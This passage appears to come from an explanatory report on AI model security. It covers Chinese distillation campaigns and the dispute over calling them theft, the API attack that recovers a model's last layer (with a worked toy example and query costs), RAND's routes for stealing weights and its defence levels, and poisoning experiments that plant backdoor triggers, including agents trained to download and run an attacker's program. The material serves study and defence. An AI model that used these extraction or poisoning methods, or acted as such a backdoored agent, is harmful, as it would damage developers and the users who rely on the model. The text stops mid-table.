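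Safety researchers have a similar problem. They often send a model thousands of repetitive, probing questions, and if the provider secretly weakens the answers, their published results won't describe the model other people use. The agencies want providers to tell researchers and outside evaluators about such changes. This would protect researchers the provider knows about, but perhaps not a doctoral student with an ordinary account.

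Differential privacy, another method the agencies suggest, adds controlled random noise to a model's output so that each answer reveals little. More noise gives more protection but makes the answers less accurate for everyone. The agencies acknowledge this trade-off and suggest combining a modest amount of noise with limits on the number of requests.

There is some evidence that safeguards on particular subjects can work. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to extract cybersecurity skills from its Fable model, found that the safeguards spoiled the results, and gave up. Zhipu's employees then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they judged the protection to be weaker. The safeguards were a partial success for Anthropic, but across the industry they mostly shifted the extraction attempts to other models.

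Developers warn each other about copying to some extent, but Toner testified that company lawyers advise limiting these warnings because of competition law. She asked the Justice Department to issue clearer guidance. She also warned against policies aimed only at distillation, because staff who look for copied answers can't spend the same hours looking for people who use the model to plan cyberattacks.

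### Whether distillation is the core of the strategy

The NSA, CISA and FBI make a stronger claim than the developers did in February. They call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' AI development, and infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That effort is some evidence that distillation is important to the companies, but it doesn't show how much better the resulting models are.

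DeepSeek is the company most often associated with distillation, yet it accounted for under 1 per cent of the exchanges in Anthropic's February count, while MiniMax accounted for nearly 80 per cent. DeepSeek's activity looked like a modest experiment until the September count, which recorded 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of July. The February figure did not directly contradict the agencies, because it covered only Claude and they were writing about several American developers' models.

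The agencies say the six companies they name extracted "billions of tokens", a token being a word or part of one. Toner puts the training data of leading models at several trillion words. A few billion tokens would be around a thousandth of that, so distillation can't be the core by quantity. It could still matter a great deal, because a small set of well-chosen examples late in training can improve particular skills. That is why the Shanghai researchers thought it worth assembling just 10,750 examples.

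The advisory has a more basic problem with dates. The agencies state that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but the agencies' list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025.

Later versions explain part of this. DeepSeek kept the V3 name for V3.1 in August 2025 and V3.2 in December, so answers from GPT-5 could have gone into a model called V3. But nobody could have distilled GPT-5 by mid-2025. The simplest explanation is that the agencies meant an end date of late 2025, though this is a guess.

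The dates matter more for the agencies' claim that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. That figure comes from the technical report on the original V3. At least eight of the 12 models on the list did not exist when DeepSeek released V3, so they can't have contributed to it. Older OpenAI models could have, and Microsoft's observations in 2024 are better evidence for that than the list is.

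The entry for Moonshot has smaller oddities. It includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download, so training on its answers hardly extracts anything secret. The agencies also say Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, an attempt by Zhipu on Fable. Moonshot told Chinese media that K3 improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation.

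This suggests that a defender should still treat the advisory as good evidence that the campaigns happened, but as weaker evidence of which model was trained on which other model's answers.

### How much a student learns

Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also found that a student model can acquire dangerous abilities in biology or hacking from conversations that contain little about either, because better general reasoning helps in those areas too. It gives no scores or sample sizes, so outsiders can't judge the size of the effect.

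However, an earlier study by Gudibande and colleagues (2023) found that imitation copies a stronger model's style more than its capability, according to *AI-assisted annotations*, a set of study notes, written with Claude's help, on Anthropic's February post. The study predates models that write out long chains of reasoning. The recent campaigns targeted that reasoning, and a student model learns much more from copying the steps of a proof than from copying the tone of an answer.

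The Frontier Model Forum warns that a distilled model may learn most of its teacher's coding skill but little of its safety training. The distilled model's developer can add safeguards, but has to build them from scratch if it deleted every refusal from the training data.

Toner's estimate is more cautious than the government's. She told the Senate that there is strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies and that they get some benefit from it. But she said it is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they keep up. A company can speed up or skip parts of training by distilling, but it can't obtain a whole model. Chinese researchers also make real advances of their own. Toner testified in April, before Anthropic published its much larger counts, though more traffic wouldn't by itself show a greater benefit.

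An American official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. But two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The history of DeepSeek's V4 gives the second view some support. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) reports that DeepSeek first tried to train the model on Huawei's chips, failed, and went back to Nvidia's, which delayed the release significantly. DeepSeek itself said the finished model was about three to six months behind the best. If answers from American models were enough to build a leading model, the choice of chips would have mattered less.

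### The delays of late 2026

Better safeguards offered a rough test of how much the Chinese developers relied on distillation. If it mattered, blocking it should slow them down.

Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights, in November 2026, but had not done so by 26 November. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI did not immediately comment.

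The same report forecasts a larger slowdown for Moonshot, whose major releases could come a year or more apart instead of every six months. The cause would be the loss of computing power, because a US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies. Moonshot's possible delay is therefore not evidence about the effects of distillation, although headlines often mention the two together.

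Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, told VOA that safeguards against distillation hinder the later stage of training, in which a developer refines an existing model for an interim release. Limits on computing, he said, hinder the long first stage that a new flagship model needs. Z.AI's record doesn't quite fit this account. On 23 November it managed an interim release, GLM-5.4, built on an existing model of 750 billion weights, while its flagship ran late.

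A single anonymous source is weak evidence, and a company that has missed a deadline may prefer to blame foreign restrictions. If the source is right, distillation was useful enough that losing it delayed Z.AI, but the company still had something to release without it.

### Whether it is theft

American officials and some experts readily call this kind of copying theft. The security executive Dmitri Alperovitch has attributed part of China's rapid progress to "theft via distillation". In a memorandum of April 2026, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale campaigns to extract American capabilities. It promised to share information, help companies coordinate and consider ways to hold those responsible to account. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter abroad and sent a formal protest to Beijing. Uren thought these measures were reasonable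 but too weak to stop the practice, and complained that the memorandum left out limits on chip exports.

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander". An American official told Reuters that, in talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Anthropic's September accusation, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

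The American agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. Reuters found government documents that encourage distillation, particularly to bring cheap AI into factories, but none that told companies to distil American models.

Distillation itself is legal, and Chinese researchers have published papers describing their use of OpenAI's models. In April 2025, for example, Alibaba's researchers explained how they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create training material for small Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms contain a similar restriction. Someone who buys access under their own name and ignores such a term has broken a contract, while paying with a stolen card or using a stolen key is also fraud, whatever the model is used for.

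It is harder to say whether the law protects the answers themselves as the developer's property. Toner thinks a distiller who recreates a competitor's training data might be acquiring trade secrets by improper means. Just Security calls this a novel question and suggests that American law on unauthorised computer access may fit better, because the distillers used false credentials to get around restrictions. Either way, a US court would struggle to enforce a judgment against engineers in China.

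Just Security therefore prefers measures that don't depend on a conviction. The US could add DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List, which requires American exporters to get a licence before supplying the companies on it. To list a company, the government needs only reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that it threatens national security or foreign policy interests. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, for other reasons, and Anthropic's figures suggest that the listing did not deter it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that both the list and sanctions would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft.

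Many people find the complaint hypocritical because the American developers trained their models on internet text, often without permission and perhaps against the websites' terms. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security replies that writers and publishers can sue American companies in American courts, that the distillers used tens of thousands of fake accounts, and that the government has its own interest in keeping these abilities from the Chinese military.

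The reply is strong on fraud and national security but weaker on the use of the word "theft". If training on someone's published work without permission is not theft, it is hard to see why training on answers that a customer has paid for should be. American and Chinese developers also borrow from each other. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American companies now build products on Chinese open-weight models. However, the Chinese developers published those weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic does not even sell Claude in China.

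Unlike ordinary theft, copying a model through its answers leaves the original developer with its model and does not reveal the weights. But the developer loses some of its lead, and a competitor saves some of the cost of catching up.

The accused companies may also be unsure when ordinary use of a foreign model becomes organised collection of its answers. According to one person familiar with the discussions, Chinese developers have asked the industry ministry in Beijing about this in recent months.

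## Copying the weights themselves

An attacker who wants a model's own weights, not just a student model trained on its answers, can either compute them from those answers or copy the file that contains them all. Researchers have used answers to compute all the weights of some small models, but only one layer of a large language model.

### Solving for the weights

Florian Tramèr and colleagues started this line of research in 2016 with simple models that companies offered through APIs. Suppose the bank puts a credit-scoring model online. The model multiplies each of 30 facts about an applicant by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. An attacker doesn't know the 30 weights or the constant. Each exact probability gives the attacker one equation, so 31 well-chosen applications are enough to work out all 31 numbers.

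A large language model has billions of weights in dozens of layers, and the steps between layers are not linear, so nobody knows how to solve for all the weights. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) calls complete recovery impractical at that size. The last layer is easier because it only multiplies and adds. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used that simplicity to compute the last layer of two commercial models through their API.

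### A model with five words

Before a language model picks the next word, it condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The length of that list is the model's width. The last layer holds a set of weights for each word in the vocabulary, one weight for each number in the hidden state. To score a word, the model multiplies each number in the hidden state by the matching weight and adds up the results. It then turns the scores into probabilities.

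For example, suppose a toy model has a width of two and a vocabulary of five words. Prompt A produces the hidden state (3, 1), prompt B produces (1, 2) and prompt C produces (5, 0). The attacker sees only the scores and doesn't know these numbers or the weights.

| Word | Secret weights | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fee | 1, 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| card | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
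| loan | 1, 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| rate | 2, 1 | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| bank | 1, −1 | 2 | −1 | 5 |

Every score for C is twice the score for A minus the score for B. For "rate", that is 2 × 7 − 4 = 10. A fourth prompt would give some other mixture of A and B. The model computes all five scores from two hidden numbers, so they vary in only two independent ways instead of five. An attacker who keeps collecting sets of scores until new ones are only mixtures of earlier ones will count two independent sets, and so learn the model's width.

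The scores for one prompt are z = Wx, where x is the hidden state and W is the last layer, a matrix with one row per word and h columns, where h is the model's width. The scores for many prompts form a matrix Q = WX, where each column of X is the hidden state for one prompt. The rank of Q, which is its number of linearly independent columns, cannot exceed h, and in practice it equals h once the attacker has used at least h varied prompts.

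The attacker can also get a version of the layer by using the scores for A and B as its weights. "Fee" then has the weights 3 and 1, "rate" has 7 and 4, and so on. With the made-up hidden state (2, −1) for prompt C, "rate" scores 7 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 10, as before. The made-up layer is the real one multiplied by a two-by-two matrix. Both give the same scores for every prompt, so the attacker can't tell them apart by querying the model. This is what it means to recover a layer "up to a linear transformation".

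Real models round their numbers, so no set of scores is an exact mixture of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore used standard singular value decomposition, which ranks the independent directions in the data by strength, and looked for where the strength suddenly drops. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. On GPT-2 Small, which has a published width of 768, the method found 757. The team checked and found that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

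### From the toy to a commercial API

No commercial API known to the team returned a score for every word. OpenAI's API returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five most likely words. Its logit bias setting let customers add up to 100 points to the scores of words they chose.

The attacker combines the two features by adding 100 points to four unlikely words, which pushes them into the top five beside the word that already ranked first. If one of them now scores 88 points above that word, its true score is 12 points below it. The attacker then repeats this with the next four words.

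To find that a model's width is 2,048, an attacker needs slightly more than 2,048 prompts and, for each prompt, scores for about as many words. That comes to about 4.2 million scores, or about a million queries if each query returns four scores. Carlini and colleagues report using fewer than 4 million queries for a model of that width.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
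|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission in advance and confirmed that all five widths were correct. The team computed the last layer only for ada and babbage, to protect the weights of the other three models, and deleted the data afterwards.

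### The fixes, and what later work achieved

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response. Removing logit bias would stop the attack, but some customers use it, for example to restrict a model's answers to "yes" and "no". A milder fix is to prevent customers from using logit bias and getting probabilities in the same request. The attack still works under this restriction but costs about ten times as much.

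*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers have removed logit bias and show only the probability of the word the model chose. The claim about probabilities may be overstated, since *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models still expose scores for the top 20 words. But without logit bias, an attacker can't use the 2024 method to get scores for the rest of the vocabulary.

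Ellis and colleagues found a way around the restriction, but it takes many queries. They send strange prompts, such as mixtures of emoji, Braille and mathematical symbols, after which the model might produce any of thousands of words. They repeat each prompt until the same large set of words has appeared for every prompt, and record the probability each time. This gives them a table like the one for the toy model. They also time how long the model takes to start answering, which depends partly on how many layers it has.

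The researchers tested the method, which estimates a model's dimensions but recovers none of its weights, on 32 open models whose true dimensions they could look up. The estimated width was off by 23 per cent on average and exactly right for four models. For models with more than three billion weights, the estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53 per cent, so a model with 100 billion weights might come out at 50 or 150 billion. For models of this size, the method needs more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost more than $200,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million.

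### Why the attack stops at one layer

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to continue to the layer below, because the steps there are not linear. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, gives another reason. In a toy network of width 64, he showed that 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one part of the layer below could change without altering any output. An attacker can't recover those weights with any number of queries, because the outputs don't depend on them. Khilar, an independent researcher, worked only with toy models and leaves open whether the same holds for real ones.

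The last layer is also a small part of a large model. The biggest version of Meta's LLaMA has 65 billion weights. Its width is 8,192 and its vocabulary is 32,000, so its last layer contains about 262 million weights, or 0.4 per cent of the total. In the version with 7 billion weights, the share is nearly 2 per cent.

A thief can't run 0.4 per cent of a model. The width gives a competitor a clue to the model's size and running costs, though Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer. Hiding the scores doesn't protect the model's abilities. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a mathematics experiment in which a student model gained 12 per cent of the teacher's private capability from the top scores but 96 per cent from text the teacher had generated.

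### Thirty-eight routes to the file

An attacker who wants all of a model's weights has to get hold of the file that contains them. The standard study of how attackers might do this is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND. Its researchers interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 attack routes in nine groups.

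| Group | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a known flaw in software that nobody has updated |
| Misusing existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Breaking the access control system | 4 | Finding a flaw in the login software |
| Going around the main defences | 3 | Finding a less protected copy |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Planting malicious code in machine-learning software |
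| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Reading data from a machine's electrical emissions |
| Physical access | 7 | Plugging in a device |
| Suppliers | 3 | Compromising a vendor that has access |
| People | 5 | Bribing an employee, or placing a spy in a job |

Most of the routes have nothing to do with AI, and attackers have already used the vast majority against other targets. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer. The attack on LiteLLM combined two groups of routes, suppliers and credentials.

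Each group can give attackers a separate way in, so RAND warns that heavy spending on one does not make up for neglecting another. For example, a bribed engineer can still steal the weights from a company with excellent network security.

### Five kinds of attacker and five levels of defence

RAND sorts attacks into five classes by the attacker's resources and defines a security level (SL) to match each. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

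| Level | Should stop | Measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Limited access with a log, a second login factor, prompt software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, hardware login keys, outside testing |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, dishonest employees | Access only through restricted software, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of defence |
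| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network except in production, eight layers |

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and thought that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Eight of the 38 routes are probably feasible only for attackers in the top two classes. A company that plans only for criminals can therefore ignore those eight if it is right about who its attackers are.

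The levels are based on expert judgement. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but much less about states. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. RAND's feasibility scores for each route are rough averages of such opinions, and each score describes a single operation. If one attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 65 per cent.

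### How long the copying takes

The size of model weights helps a defender because large files take longer to send. The time needed to send a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up a trillion bytes, or 8 trillion bits. Sending it takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second, or about 93 days at 1 megabit (a million bits) a second.

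| File | At 1 gigabit a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|
| A trillion weights at one byte each | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| The same model compressed to half a byte per weight | 1.1 hours | 46 days |
| The bank's model, 8 billion weights at two bytes each | 2 minutes | 36 hours |

A thief who gets in on a Friday night could finish copying the weights over the faster connection before anyone looks at an alarm, while the slower connection gives the security team three months to notice. The limit protects the bank much less, because its file is small enough to copy out over a weekend at either speed.

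But a provider's servers must also send answers to customers. If a model writes 50 tokens a second at about four bytes each, one answer needs 1,600 bits a second, so a 1-megabit connection can carry about 600 answers at once. A provider answering a million people at once needs 1.6 gigabits a second for the text alone, and a thief with that much capacity could copy the trillion-weight model in under an hour and a half.

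The provider has to set the limit for each machine and also watch their combined traffic, because a thief who controls 100 machines, each limited to 1 megabit per second, can send a different piece of the file from each and finish in 22 hours.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some called them extremely useful and said they would barely affect honest use, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to it. The arithmetic suggests that a limit works well on a research cluster that has little reason to send anything out, and less well on servers that answer the public. RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit at SL4, because a state attacker who has taken over a machine could probably switch off a limit set in software. Someone could still carry the weights out on a drive, so SL4 also bans personal devices near the machines that store them.

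### Fewer people, fewer copies and encrypted memory

At SL2 the whole development team may still have access to the weights. At SL3 authorised staff reach them only through software that offers a few approved operations, such as running the model on a set of test questions, and sensitive requests need a second person's approval. Researchers who want to examine individual weights in a new way therefore have to wait until somebody builds that function and the security team approves it.

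The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted on limiting it to the low tens, and others considered such a cut neither feasible nor justified. RAND argues that better interfaces would reduce this disagreement, because people who can use a model without being able to copy it are a much smaller risk.

Reducing the number of copies is simpler in principle. A researcher might copy the weights to a second server for an experiment and forget about them, leaving a file that nobody monitors. SL2 requires the organisation either to prevent such copies or to search for them regularly, and searching is much easier if its AI inventory records where the weights are supposed to be. The bank could search in an afternoon and might find a copy that a developer once put on a laptop. A large provider can't keep just one copy, because every group of machines that answers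 customers needs the weights. Putting all those machines in one place would slow the service for distant users, and a single power cut could take it offline.

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a processor has to decrypt them before it can use them. Confidential computing keeps them encrypted in the machine's memory as well. The chip also proves which software it is running before it receives the key, so an intruder who takes over the server finds only scrambled data. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next important step, although RAND judged in mid-2024 that the technology was not ready for production. Confidential computing requires suitable chips, adds work to every transfer of data, and makes faults harder to trace because engineers can't look inside the running machine. It can't help if the approved software has a flaw that leaks the weights.

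### What thieves and leakers have taken

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the weights. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed version of an older Mistral model, leaked by an employee of an early customer. RAND was referring to both leaks when it wrote that at least one leading model, and arguably two, had escaped irreversibly.

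Neither leak required anyone to break into the developer's systems. Meta and Mistral had sent the files out themselves, so limits on outgoing data and encrypted memory on their own servers would have made no difference. Once an outside organisation holds the weights, a single careless employee there can leak them. Mistral had watermarked its copy, which can help a developer trace a leak but not retrieve the file.

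There appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of a leading developer's weights in 2025 or 2026. This is only mildly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Criminals do steal the use of models, which is easier than copying the weights. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) describes a decoy that Symantec, a security company, set up to look like an unprotected AI service. The decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests, including the full instructions for an agent that would plan and carry out break-ins for up to 100,000 steps while the model's owner paid for the computing. A limit on outgoing data wouldn't catch this kind of theft, because the weights stay where they are and the thief takes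 only text.

### The engineer who took everything except the weights

The best-known prosecution for stealing AI secrets concerns secrets other than model weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files covered Google's AI chips, a custom networking component, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Prosecutors first put the number of files at more than 500 and later at more than 1,000.

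While still at Google, Ding joined investor meetings for one Chinese technology company and founded another. He also had an intern use his identification card so he would seem to be in the office while he was in China, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Many accounts are out of date and still describe Ding as a convicted spy. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*,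 although at the sentencing he called it systematic and brazen.

The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 for Google's losses. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts the fine at $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

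The case shows that the defences for weights do little to protect other secrets. The evidence at the trial included more than 2,000 pages, or about 6 million bytes of text at 3,000 characters a page. At 1 megabit a second, that text would take 48 seconds to send, while the trillion-weight model would take 93 days.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers a related kind of secret, the methods and know-how that make AI systems better. These are scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and a thief can sometimes pick one up from a short chat or a glance at a screen. The study lists 44 ways to obtain them and concludes that they are harder to protect than weights, since a developer can't put its engineers' knowledge behind a restricted interface.

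### What the developers claim

Several leading developers have published security standards for their weights, but the standards use different scales. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that it had activated its ASL-3 security standard, which has more than 100 controls, including limits on outgoing data. ASL-3 is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. Anthropic aimed its standard mainly at sophisticated attackers outside government and excluded sophisticated insiders, whereas RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders too.

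Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale. Its 2025 versions recommended protection at about SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks, and higher levels for models that could greatly speed up AI research. These are targets for models that reach certain abilities, so an outsider can't tell from them what level Google has reached. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its own standard for models with "High" capability and doesn't give an equivalent RAND level.

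Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. Auditors certify companies against general standards such as ISO 27001, which covers how an organisation manages information security, but a certificate doesn't show whether a criminal group could copy a particular file. RAND describes its security levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and there seems to be no published audit of a leading developer against them. A detailed report would also help attackers, which gives developers a legitimate reason to keep the results private, though doing so is also convenient for them.

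### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer can comply with a framework that promises only modest protections, as long as it follows it.

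Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The definition covers the theft of weights only if it results in death or injury, so this part of the law would not require a developer to report that a foreign government had copied a model without hurting anyone.

The EU's AI Act goes further on protection. Since August 2025 it has required an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for general-purpose models with systemic risk and for the physical infrastructure behind them. The Act presumes such a risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. It doesn't define "adequate", but a voluntary code of practice adds some detail. Developers that sign the code must state which attackers they mean to keep out, including insiders. They must also report a serious breach, such as the theft of weights, within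 five days, even if nobody has been hurt.

The bank trains far too little to come under any of these rules. Its legal reason to guard its weights is data protection law, since the weights may contain customer details.

### Whether open-weight models make theft matter less

Because anyone can download a good model for free, many organisations' models are hardly worth stealing. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that its developer has published. The EU code similarly exempts signatories from applying its security measures to a model that is less capable than one already available for download.

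The argument is weaker for a model that is more capable than any public one. RAND's researchers cite estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, a cost that a thief avoids. Running a stolen model is comparatively cheap. Holding a trillion weights in memory at one byte each takes at least 13 AI chips with 80 gigabytes apiece, which a criminal group could rent.

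A thief's advantage lasts only until open-weight developers catch up. If they are six months behind, the thief gains about six months of early access. That could be long enough to do harm, for instance with a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. The original developer can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can't do any of this for a copy running on someone else's machines. Defenders would also lose the months in which they could have used the same model to find and fix the flaws first.

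The objection also doesn't cover a thief who is after private data, such as the customer chats behind the bank's fine-tuned weights.

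## Data poisoning, in experiments and in practice

Unlike theft, poisoning changes how a model behaves. An attacker can do it without access to the weights, by writing text that the model is later trained on. Until 2025, researchers generally assumed that larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text, so a few bad pages make up a smaller share of it.

### The 250-document experiment

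In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, or weights. Each model trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest.

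The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. They also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of data. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, training 72 models in total.

The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. The poisoned documents taught the model to produce gibberish after the trigger, which would make the model useless on any page that contained it. The team chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it in a newly trained model, without first turning the model into an assistant.

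They gave each model 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of its output. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A value of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a random choice among 50 equally likely tokens. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by hundreds. Charts in Anthropic's summary show that 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 or more in the other three. With 500 documents, the increase was nearly the same at all four sizes. The larger models were therefore no harder to poison. The team tested only three quantities, so the real minimum could be anywhere between 100 and 250.

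### Why the number matters more than the share

The average poisoned document was 1,680 tokens long, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-weight model trained on 260 billion tokens, 20 for each weight, so the poison made up 0.00016 per cent of its training data, or about one token in 620,000.

If the attack had required a fixed share of the training data, an attacker would have needed more poisoned documents for larger models. The last column shows how many they would have needed to match the share in the smallest model's training data.

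| Weights | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a share of 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | About 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | About 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 5,400 |

Earlier experiments had assumed much more poisoned data, typically 0.1 per cent of the training set. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, that would mean about 6 million documents of this length. Few attackers could get that many documents into a training set unnoticed, but almost anyone can put 250 pages online.

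A plausible reason for the result is that clean text hardly ever contains the trigger. Even a large amount of clean text therefore teaches the model very little about what should normally follow the trigger, and does little to undo the poison.

Anthropic argues that the finding helps defenders more than attackers, because an attacker's main difficulty has been getting a particular page into the training data, and someone who could guarantee one page could make it longer. This is fair for a single page, but larger datasets also draw on more websites, which gives an attacker more places to try.

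The experiment has three important limits. It doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model to do something more harmful than produce gibberish, such as leak data or write unsafe code. The models were also small by current standards, and leading developers train on many times more text. The team didn't put the 72 models through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, which might remove the backdoor. In a separate test, the team taught a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. Further training on clean text gradually weakened this behavior, at a speed that depended on how the team had mixed the poisoned text into the training data.

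### Follow-ups with harmful behaviour

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned data could teach an agent a more dangerous behaviour, downloading a program from the attacker's server and running it. They trained models with up to 4 billion weights and turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The poisoned data made up 0.1 per cent of the first stage of training, and all the later stages used clean data.

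One trigger was a string of rare characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in an employee's ordinary request. The researchers gave each agent about 1,000 requests, running each request 32 times.

| Trigger and measure | 600 million weights | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
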